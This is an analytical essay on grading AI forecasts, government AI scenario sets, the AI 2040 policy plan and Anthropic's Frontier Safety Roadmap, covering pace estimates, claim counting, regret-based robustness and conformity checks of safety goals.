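The 65% is an average over categories, so all the predictions about computing power count together as one. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, so they make up almost half of the 75% average. The authors prefer categories because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This reason is sensible, and the choice is very unlikely to have been self-serving, since it made their scenario look less accurate. Publishing the weights with the scenario would still have been better, because then nobody could have chosen them after seeing the results.

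A second choice is which forecast path to compare with METR's *time horizon*, the length of programming task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The authors used the horizon for an 80% success rate. They found it was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their April 2025 model that leads to superhuman programming in March 2027. Compared with the path on the graph they had shared at the time, which contained an error, it was growing at only 0.66 times the pace. With five equally weighted categories, this choice alone would move the overall result by almost eight points.

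The corrected path better shows how fast AI is moving relative to what the authors believed. But readers in 2025 saw the faulty graph, so the error should count against the authors when someone is deciding how far to trust their published numbers.

The starting value for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research, caused the largest distortion. The authors had predicted an uplift of 1.9 for software research by the end of 2026. After they published, a randomised trial by METR found that programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The authors then lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their old one for the start of that year.

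Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.3 today and predicts 1.5 in a year. A year later she learns that it was 1.1 at the start and is now 1.3. Uplift grew by 0.2, as she predicted, but it only reached the level where she thought it had started, so a grader who looks at levels will calculate a pace of zero. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that their score of 17% for uplift was low mostly for this reason. The AI Futures Project told another reader that the grading was "arguably" too harsh. A grader can avoid the problem by reporting the error in the starting value separately from the error in growth.

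*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026. It put reality at about 70–90% of the predicted pace and used 75% to work out dates. Progress may have sped up since February, but the set of measures had also changed. The update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and split uplift into two measures. Dropping a measure as far behind as SWE-bench raises the average even if nothing else changes. Showing a real change in pace would have required scoring the old set of measures again as well.

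The largest miss in August was public concern about AI, as measured by a survey. The authors felt that AI had become much more prominent than the survey suggested and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. One of them later agreed that readers should trust the chosen measure over the authors' impressions. A better reason to leave public concern out of the pace estimate is that it has little to do with how fast AI improves. That reason applied before the result was known, so the authors could have excluded it from the start.

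### From a pace to a date

The scenario's *takeoff*, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing 21 and 33 by the pace gives the takeoff's new start and end dates, in months after publication.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as written) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
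| 84% (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% (August 2026) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% (February 2026) | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The choice between 65% and 84%, both calculated from the same 15 predictions, moves the end of the takeoff by almost a year.

The arithmetic assumes a constant pace. If progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace for the nine months to the end of 2025 and then matched it, it would stay only about three months behind, and the takeoff would begin in April 2027. In February the authors expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, and their model of AI progress moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. However, AI that helps with AI research should speed up progress. The model includes this effect for software but not for hardware design, and including it there would make the dates earlier.

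Progress can also run below 100% of the scenario's pace and still be faster than the authors expected. They have said that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the five, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman programmer, which the scenario reaches in March 2027. By the same arithmetic, a date in mid-2030 implies a pace of a little under 40%, so a pace of 65% was considerably faster than Lifland's median implied.

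In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that reality was ahead of the scenario on one important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR had studied the AI developer Anthropic from the inside and estimated that it was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November.

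This result is compatible with the 75% from August, which averaged many measures over the whole period since publication, whereas the November figure covers one quantity at one company. The November figure is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives the authors' 1.7, and the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range. A true value of 1.2 might well erase the five-month lead. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't redo the assessment.

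The authors' forecasts moved a great deal over the year. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming was 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030. By November all the authors expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Lifland's forecast had therefore moved at least two years earlier in three months, a larger shift than any choice of average could have produced.

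Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also took METR's report seriously but did not go as far. He agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and worried that people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

### Counting claims instead of measuring pace

Another way to grade a scenario is to count how many of its claims have come true. By April 2026 an outside observer had sorted 53 claims from AI 2027 into six groups: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The observer's headline figure was 51%, but other ways of counting the same claims give very different figures.

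| What counts as a success | Out of which claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 31 that are neither "emerging" nor untestable | 87% |

The lowest figure counts claims as failures even if their dates have not arrived. The highest leaves out 22 claims, and some of the "emerging" ones may never come true. Both of the higher figures also count claims that are merely on track as if they had already come true. It would be better to count only claims whose deadlines have passed and check whether each came true.

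None of the six groups means "false", so the worst grade a claim can receive is "behind", which implies that it will come true eventually. The list also isn't a fully independent check on the authors' grading, because the observer used that grading as one of the reference points.

The most useful finding is that most of the predicted capabilities were arriving later than the scenario said, while several security developments came earlier. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a comparable system appears in the scenario. Using a single pace for the whole scenario would hide this difference, because it assumes that all parts speed up or slow down together.

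### Wrong as a whole, but still testable

A long list of claims will almost certainly contain errors even if each claim is very likely. If 53 claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.9⁵³, or about 0.4%, although the forecaster should expect about 48 to come true. Claims about one technology are correlated, which raises the chance that all are right, but almost every detailed scenario would still fail if graders rejected it for one wrong detail.

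In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off in which vague statements are more likely to be true, but working out a specific story can be valuable even if that story is unlikely. A grader can account for this by checking whether capabilities, revenue and other predicted trends moved in the predicted direction and order, and at about what speed, rather than grading the story as a whole.

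Predicting the direction of AI progress is a weak test of a scenario, since few people in 2025 expected AI to get worse. Predicting its speed is a harder test, but finding that progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace means little unless we know how well other people's forecasts did.

### What other forecasters expected

The closest thing to a baseline is a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and analysed the results with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. The last column below divides the actual change by the change the median forecast predicted, which gives a simple pace multiplier.

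| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 |
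| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

By this calculation the median pace is 1.06, so the typical respondent expected slightly too little change, while AI 2027 predicted too much. But both predicted too much progress on SWE-bench, which suggests that the scenario's miss there had more to do with a surprise about the test than with its unusual views. The starting value also matters here. The survey first gave 55% as the best SWE-bench score and changed this to 71.7% only after OpenAI announced a better model. Measured from 55%, the pace is 0.78.

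The scenario's revenue forecast was much more accurate than the survey's, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the survey because its starting figure was for August 2024. By December the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

The respondents were not typical forecasters. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey can therefore show whether AI 2027 was more accurate than forecasts by other people who expected fast progress, but not how it compares with forecasts by sceptics.

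*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares actual progress with Todd's own 2025 forecasts and with those of superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders. Almost everyone except the company leaders had expected slower progress. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and the actual score was 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

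Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. It was unusually bullish but still underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be making $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was making about $65 billion. For the rest of the forecast, Todd relies on the authors' own estimate of 70–90%, so he does not grade it independently.

A harder problem is that these outcomes share a cause. AI improved faster than most people expected for about 18 months, so almost everyone who had predicted fast progress did well on many questions at once. As with the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, a dozen such successes may provide little more evidence than one. They favour the scenario's authors over people who expected slow progress in 2025 and 2026, but they hardly help in choosing between two people who expected fast progress.

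### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He reviews it year by year in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He correctly predicted training runs costing over $100 million, models that "think" longer before answering, and teams of cooperating AI agents. He also predicted American limits on chip exports, but dated them two years too late. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected AI companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

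Kokotajlo's largest miss concerned politics. He had predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate worlds for different ideological groups by 2026. In the interview he first says he basically got this wrong, then says the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. He may be right, since the people who run propaganda campaigns don't publish their results. But if nobody can measure the effect, the prediction should count as ungradable, and a grader should be as reluctant to excuse it as to call it a hit. Kokotajlo also concedes that his predictions about chip factories included too few numbers for anyone to judge how wrong they were.

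The essay is impressive as a five-year forecast, but people are rereading it partly because it did well. Scenarios from 2021 that failed have presumably attracted fewer interviews. Arb Research avoided this selection bias by grading science fiction writers it had not picked for their accuracy. A fair test of scenarios would likewise choose them before anyone knew how they turned out.

In "Situational Awareness", a long essay published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and recommended that the United States protect its leading companies' secrets. After two years, one grader scored eight of his predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The share on track is three out of eight if all the predictions count, or three out of four if those still open or too early to judge are excluded.

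The prediction that the grader marked wrong was that freely available models would fade while secret methods gave American companies a lasting lead. At the time, such models were about three to six months behind the best ones. A reader objected that the leading companies were still ahead, so the prediction had not clearly failed. The dispute is about what Aschenbrenner meant. The grader interpreted the essay as a careful reader in 2024 would have, arguing that its policy advice depends on that broader reading. The grader also said that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict. Stating this condition in advance limits the grader's freedom later, and few of the other gradings do it.

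### Why early success does not confirm the later steps

Some steps of a scenario are harder to predict than others. *Checking in on AI-2027* acknowledges that the claims for mid-2025 were the easiest to verify, and most of them described products that companies were already building. Kokotajlo similarly notes that AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead than "What 2026 Looks Like" but includes more technological changes, such as AI systems that keep learning while in use and an explosive growth in intelligence. A method that predicted five ordinary years well may therefore be untested on the kind of changes AI 2027 describes within a single year.

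As in the 2022 tournament, a scenario's early success also can't distinguish between people who agreed about the early steps. The survey's outcomes did little to distinguish between its respondents either. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores, but they were about as accurate overall as those who expected this later. Other people agree about the scores but disagree about what they mean for work outside a test.

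The November estimate is more informative because it concerns the mechanism behind the takeoff, AI speeding up AI research. Someone who thought this would not happen before 2030 had reason to predict a much smaller acceleration in 2026. METR's estimate is therefore evidence against that view, though weaker evidence than a direct measurement would be.

It does not test the whole mechanism, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect superintelligence much later usually doubt a different step. They accept that AI may automate AI research, but think that further progress will then depend on data from other fields, which is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on this later step. Testing it requires dated predictions about work outside AI research, such as how soon AI will match the best human experts in fields where feedback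 takes months. These predictions should be collected from both sides before the results arrive.

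## Checking governance scenarios and recommended plans

*AI 2027* gave graders a single path with dates, but governments more often publish several futures without saying which is likely. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, which civil servants can use to test their policies. The office did not assess how likely each one is, assumed the UK government would not intervene, and expects the real future to combine elements of all five. A few weeks later, on 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presented "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". A checker can still test parts of both documents.

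### Whether a set of scenarios can miss

The office built its scenarios from six uncertainties and scored each from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are roughly the limits of what it considers plausible for 2030. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries have AI nearly as good as the best.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
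|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A coverage test checks whether events fell within the set. This set can hardly fail when each column is tested separately, because every column contains both a 1 and a 5, so the authors deserve no credit for passing.

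Comparing events with whole rows is stricter. Six scores with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, and only 1,220 of them (about 8%) lie within one point of some scenario on all six scores. Many combinations make little sense and need no scenario, so 8% isn't the probability of a match. But events could still match none of the scenarios. For example, the office acknowledges that very capable AI might coexist with low adoption if laws, culture or restricted access hold organisations back. None of its scenarios describes this, since adoption is 4 or 5 wherever capability is 3 or more.

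Anyone who plans to grade the scenarios in 2030 should decide now how close is close enough. They will also need to choose which scores to use, because Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution in the narrative but 2 in the annex on changes since the last edition.

Scenario sets sometimes omit futures deliberately. For the earlier edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, cut them to 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. It left out any largely benign future to give policymakers problems to work on. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, likewise omitted any future in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. If such a future arrives, it will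 be weak evidence about the think tank's foresight, but readers who took the scenarios as a guide to what was likely will have been misled.

Comparing several sets of scenarios can reveal omissions, but agreement between them is weak evidence that they are complete, because the same people may have worked on more than one. Hamish Hobbs, for example, was the lead author of the OECD's four-scenario *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, advised on the British set, and contributed to the think tank's.

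### Premises that can be checked today

In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights", and the office's lowest capability score describes AI that cannot drive breakthroughs on its own. In September 2026, three months after publication, AI solved an open mathematical problem that Todd's comparison of forecasts, described earlier, ranks with the Millennium Prize problems. A defender could reply that mathematics is a special case because its answers are easy to check. The premise may still hold for fields such as strategy and negotiation, but the office would have to rewrite it to apply only to such fields.

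Events also made the earlier edition's slow-progress scenario, "AI Disappoints", outdated. In it, the big laboratories are only just moving beyond advanced generative AI by 2030. The office has since replaced it with "Slow Burn", explaining that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

The office sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, so the classification depends on the current trend. It reports that METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months, but elsewhere the same document gives a doubling time of about seven months. In the scenarios where progress continues, AI can complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. Starting from 12 hours, AI would reach a working month of 167 hours in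 early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. A scenario the office classes as continued progress could therefore be a marked slowdown from the faster rate. The time horizon covers only programming tasks, and the office warns against extrapolating from one measure, so this calculation doesn't refute the scenarios. But anyone who prefers a scenario because it continues the trend should specify which doubling time they mean.

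A checker can also look for conflicting premises. The office says its scenarios include no UK policy, so that departments can test their own. But in Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, and it's hard to see how it could join such an agreement without a policy. A department that used this scenario to test a proposal for international standards would be testing it in a world that already has them.

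### Signs that one scenario is unfolding

For its scenarios, the 2025 edition listed "key turning points in 2025", which can now be checked. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems that need less computing power. Instead, according to the office itself, general-purpose chatbots developed into agents, and the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025.

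In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and open-source researchers respond by building systems that need less computing power. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. That resembles the predicted effect but doesn't confirm the predicted cause, so a grader should score the cause and effect separately.

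The 2026 edition no longer lists turning points, and the first dated events in its narratives come in 2028. Both slow scenarios include a fall in the value of AI companies that year. A crash would therefore be evidence for these two scenarios over the other three, but it would not show which of the two was unfolding, the one where security holds or the one where criminals and hostile states have the upper hand. The office advises users to work out for themselves what they need to monitor.

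Centre for Future Generations researchers did more of this work in advance. They set thresholds for their main uncertainties, such as AI that can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. They also sketched how scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, would change in each scenario. In the slow scenarios, scores rise from 0.75 in 2024 by about 0.05 to 0.1 a year, reaching about 0.85 at most by the end of 2025. In the fastest scenario, the score reaches 1.21 by then. The actual score was 1.13, according to the survey of AI forecasts discussed in the previous section.

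This result favours the fast scenarios, but the measurement is a concern because the survey started from 0.61 rather than 0.75, a difference larger than a year's progress in the slow scenarios. The result also can't show which fast scenario is unfolding, because the think tank's "Arms Race" and "Diplomacy" scenarios follow the same path on this test until 2027. A government would want to prepare for them very differently.

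### Robust against which futures?

People often use scenarios to find a *robust* policy, one that does tolerably well whatever happens. One way to measure robustness is *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same scenario. In the invented example below, each cell gives a policy's payoff, with its regret in brackets.

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Largest regret | Omitted scenario 5 | Largest regret with scenario 5 |
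|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 2 (4) | 1 (5) | 5 | 2 (5) | 5 |
| B | 5 (3) | 5 (1) | 5 (1) | 4 (2) | 3 | 0 (7) | 7 |
| C | 3 (5) | 4 (2) | 6 (0) | 6 (0) | 5 | 7 (0) | 5 |

With four scenarios, B looks like the safe choice because its largest regret is 3, against 5 for the others. Adding the fifth scenario makes B the worst choice, even though the policies haven't changed, so we can't judge a claim that B is robust until we know which scenarios its supporters used. The result also depends on which policies are compared. If C were left out, A and B would tie with a largest regret of 3, whether or not the fifth scenario was included.

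The method also ignores likelihood, so the fifth scenario has the same effect whether its chance is 1% or 50%. If the first four scenarios are equally likely, B and C have the same average payoff across those four, 4.75, and C moves ahead if the fifth scenario has any chance of happening. A overtakes B only if that chance exceeds 20%. Readers cannot make this comparison when authors decline to give probabilities.

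A checker can still ask critics to look for a future that would change the choice. Here, B stops being the best choice if an added scenario gives it a payoff more than 5 below that of the best alternative. If several people with different views look for such a future and find no plausible one, the claim that B is robust deserves more trust.

The Government Office for Science describes a case in which the Department of Health and Social Care assumed AI would be advanced and tested its policies against the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. Given how fast AI has improved, that was a reasonable assumption about capability, but all three scenarios also put adoption at 4 or 5. The department left out Slow Burn, the only scenario in which public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems keep adoption low and some health services hesitate to use AI. It then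 interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether its scenarios were credible and complete. The department called this validation, but the interviews could only collect opinions.

### Writing a plan out step by step

Before anyone adopts a recommended plan, its authors can at least check whether they can describe it working. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed this as a standard test. A policy's author writes a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives.

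Vague proposals fail quickly. Someone who wants America to "win the race" to advanced AI has to say what it would do with a one-year lead while China hurried to catch up. Other proposals miss the main problem. In AI 2027, the leading company has a system it may not be able to control and a Chinese rival two months behind. A law making developers liable for harm might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it would not help with the choice the company now faces. Supporters of liability can answer that they meant to solve a different part of the problem. The AI Futures Project accepts this, but suggests they ask how much they had to change the scenario they expect before their policy made a difference.

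The test changed the group's plan. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI surpassed human programmers. While writing the story, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways to verify it, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They then added a crash programme to develop that technology.

The group itself says that passing the test is only a minimum requirement. It compares a written scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which can expose a bad design but doesn't win the contract. The test also depends on which difficulties the author thinks of, and the same group devised the test and wrote the plan.

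Outside readers can find what a plan's authors overlooked. One reader of AI 2040 admired its detail but thought it rested on unstated political assumptions. One was that by 2028 American leaders would see AI as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from relations with China. We will know by the end of 2028 whether they do. The reader also pointed out that AI 2040 has no branch in which the US government takes over the AI companies, though promising to do so might be popular in an election.

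A commenter on the original proposal objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may mislead. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally if its authors argue that he will probably do so in the way the plan needs. That is a fair answer, but it turns a hidden assumption into a forecast, which needs a probability.

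The group also acknowledges that writing out a detailed story can make its author too confident in the plan, because people judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them. One remedy is to list the steps the plan needs, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each have only a 35% chance of all happening.

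Timing is another premise to recheck. Plan A assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but its authors' November 2026 forecasts, described in the previous section, put automated AI researchers in 2027. Automated AI researchers are an earlier milestone than superintelligence, so the dates don't contradict each other. But if superintelligence also comes before 2030, governments may have too little time to build the means of verification, and the plan could fail even if its measures are sound.

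### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Many organisations use scenarios without claiming that they predict anything, so it may be fairer to judge them by whether they lead to better decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely and keep asking for them, which is evidence of demand but not of better decisions.

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 pieces of research and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims made about scenarios. Researchers from RAND, where formal scenario planning began in the 1950s, carried out the underlying study, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the finding. They identified only one empirical study of how scenario planning affects organisations' performance. It found that firms in British water supply and IT consulting that used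 scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. This is a correlation, and profitable firms may have more money to spend on planning.

The review cites several studies that cast doubt on advocates' frequent claim that scenarios prepare people for surprises. One examined 20 scenario studies of American national security and found that they mostly extended current concerns. Another compared 22 scenario exercises, and none of those based on formal models included a surprise. Managers may also reject a scenario that contains a threat they cannot meet, even though it might be the scenario they most need to consider.

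There is better evidence that taking part changes how people think. At workshops for a Californian water agency, managers and others came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, tried to explain such effects. A *realist synthesis* searches existing research for the mechanisms that make a measure work and the conditions they need. For example, a camera in a car park might reduce theft by deterring thieves or by reminding drivers to lock their cars. Frith and Tapinos asked how scenario planning works, not whether it does, and by "works" they meant that it changes managers' thinking, which could be for the worse. They considered only managers who attended a workshop, so their account may not apply to an official who downloads a finished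 set of scenarios.

Experiments could show whether scenarios cause any improvement. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) note that researchers have tested few of the 23 distinct ways of creating scenarios. Sceptics object that a laboratory removes the complexity that scenario planning is meant to deal with, and that the effect of scenario planning comes from the whole process in a particular organisation. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the world is complex, but argue that researchers can still test whether one part of the process has a specific effect. Others can then test the same idea in a different setting, known as a conceptual replication, instead of only repeating the original procedure.

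A government that already runs scenario workshops could cheaply test whether scenarios help policy teams anticipate problems. It might randomly give teams either a set of scenarios or a plain summary of the same evidence, and ask every team to list what could make its policy fail. Two years later, assessors who did not know which teams had received scenarios could compare the lists with the problems that had arisen. This would test only one benefit over a short period, but unlike questionnaires about changed thinking, it would compare the teams' work with outcomes.

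### Averted failures and untried remedies

A forecast is *self-defeating* if it prompts actions that stop it from coming true. The British scenarios are meant to have this effect. In the 2025 edition, the Government Office for Science assumed no UK government action, but called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. If the predicted harms never appear, supporters of the government's policies can say the policies prevented them, while critics can say there was never much danger.

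| | The harm occurs | The harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy adopted | It failed, or it prevented something worse | It worked, or there was no danger |
| Remedy not adopted | The warning was right, but the remedy is untested | The warning was wrong or people were lucky, and the remedy is untested |

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is, the chance of harm is 80% without the remedy and 20% with it. If it isn't, there will be no harm. When nobody adopts the remedy and no harm occurs, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate from 50% to 17%. When a government adopts it and no harm occurs, her estimate falls only to 44%. The more effective she thinks an adopted remedy is, the less she can learn from the absence of harm about whether the danger was real.

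A period without harm is also weak evidence that the remedy works. If it works as she believes, the chance of no harm is 90%, counting the possibility that there was no danger. If it is useless, the chance is still 60%, so the absence of harm favours the remedy by only 1.5 to 1.

If inspectors found and fixed a flaw that would have let an AI system disable a power grid, that is evidence both that the danger was real and that inspection helped. Forecasters can also estimate in advance how likely the harm is if the remedy is adopted and if it isn't. Graders can score only the estimate whose condition is met, but over many such questions they could learn whether a forecaster's conditional estimates are reliable.

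Comparison cases help if they are similar enough. If ten countries required independent testing of AI models and ten did not, a lower accident rate in the first ten would be evidence that testing works. But the countries that adopted testing may already have been more careful, or may have adopted it because they had just had an accident. Randomly choosing which countries start first would solve this, though few governments would agree to it. A harder problem is that the same few companies supply their models to all twenty countries. If testing in ten countries makes a model safer everywhere, accidents will fall equally in both groups, and the comparison will show no benefit from testing.

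Plan A would have no comparison case, because an agreement between the United States and China would change AI development for the whole world. If they never sign one and AI causes a catastrophe, Plan A will have been right about the danger, but this won't show that the plan would have prevented it. Governments could still test parts of the plan beforehand. For example, one team could try to hide a forbidden training run in a data centre while another tried to find it using the proposed verification methods. Repeated trials would give a detection rate, but they could not show whether either government would act on what its inspectors found.

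## Grading an AI safety roadmap

Grading a roadmap is mostly a *conformity check*, a test of whether an organisation did what its roadmap says. Showing that following the roadmap made anyone safer takes further evidence.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is unusually well documented. The company set its first goals on 19 February 2026, covering security, misuse, policy and alignment (whether its models behave as intended). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to have a roadmap, but the research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the goals as "non-binding". Anthropic hopes that publishing them will be a "forcing function" that gets its departments to work together, and that other developers will copy the idea. It logs each change with a date and keeps the old wording in an archive, *Previous goals*. It also decides for itself whether it has met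 each goal (*self-grading*).

### A grading procedure

1. Save a copy of the original goals, including their deadlines and any stated confidence.
2. Record every change, with its date, the old and new wording and the author's reason. Note whether the deadline had already passed.
3. Class each goal as met, met after rewording, postponed, retired or pending. If a goal has been through several of these, record them all.
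4. Count the successes once leniently and once strictly, leaving pending goals out of both counts.
5. For each goal that was met, ask whether this shows that a task was done or that a risk fell.

The grader should save copies regularly instead of relying on the author's archive. In October 2026, Anthropic added two areas to its broadest security goal, but its archive has no earlier version of that goal. Small errors can also affect a grade. Anthropic's page of 5 May gave one project's deadline as 15 September, but according to the log the deadline was 30 September. The company corrected the typo in late July, but anyone who had saved only the May page could have marked the project late when it was on time.

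### How the first goals turned out

One goal was to write an internal report by 1 April on how long to keep customers' data. Keeping none protects privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished the report on 29 March. On 5 May it announced that it would not set a further goal, saying that it already had a major project under way on data retention for some future models and that other internal processes would continue the work without a public deadline.

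The goal's detailed wording allowed this, since it required Anthropic only to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that there would be none. But in the summary, Anthropic had promised to "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it", with no exception. The company may be right that it didn't need another deadline, but outsiders can't read the report and now have no date by which to expect a result.

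Another goal due on 1 April was to begin one to three ambitious security projects. Anthropic logged this as complete on 2 April, with two projects. One would explore how the company could work under extreme security, starting with an inventory of what it would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May. The other would, by 30 September, build a prototype of *provable inference*, a way to show that an output came from a particular, unaltered model.

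Ten days before the May deadline, Anthropic postponed the inventory to 30 September so it could use the same resources to speed up a broader set of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. The reason is sensible, although outsiders can't check it. The new date was still within the six months that the original goal had allowed each project to reach "a working answer".

In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments, but had not focused on the physical controls in the project description. The deadline applied only to the inventory and the analysis of costs and timelines. But Anthropic itself qualified its claim with "broadly", and the log has no record of a finished analysis. The project may still have been useful. In May, the company doubted that isolated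 networks were feasible within one or two years, and by October it planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic reported that the other prototype runs on its live systems and has caught one rare, harmless glitch. In the same log entry, the company renamed the technique "inference verification" because "provable" suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary. The change may be good engineering, but it loosened the description just as the company declared success. Specialists could judge whether the prototype meets the older description, perhaps starting with the post on provable inference listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

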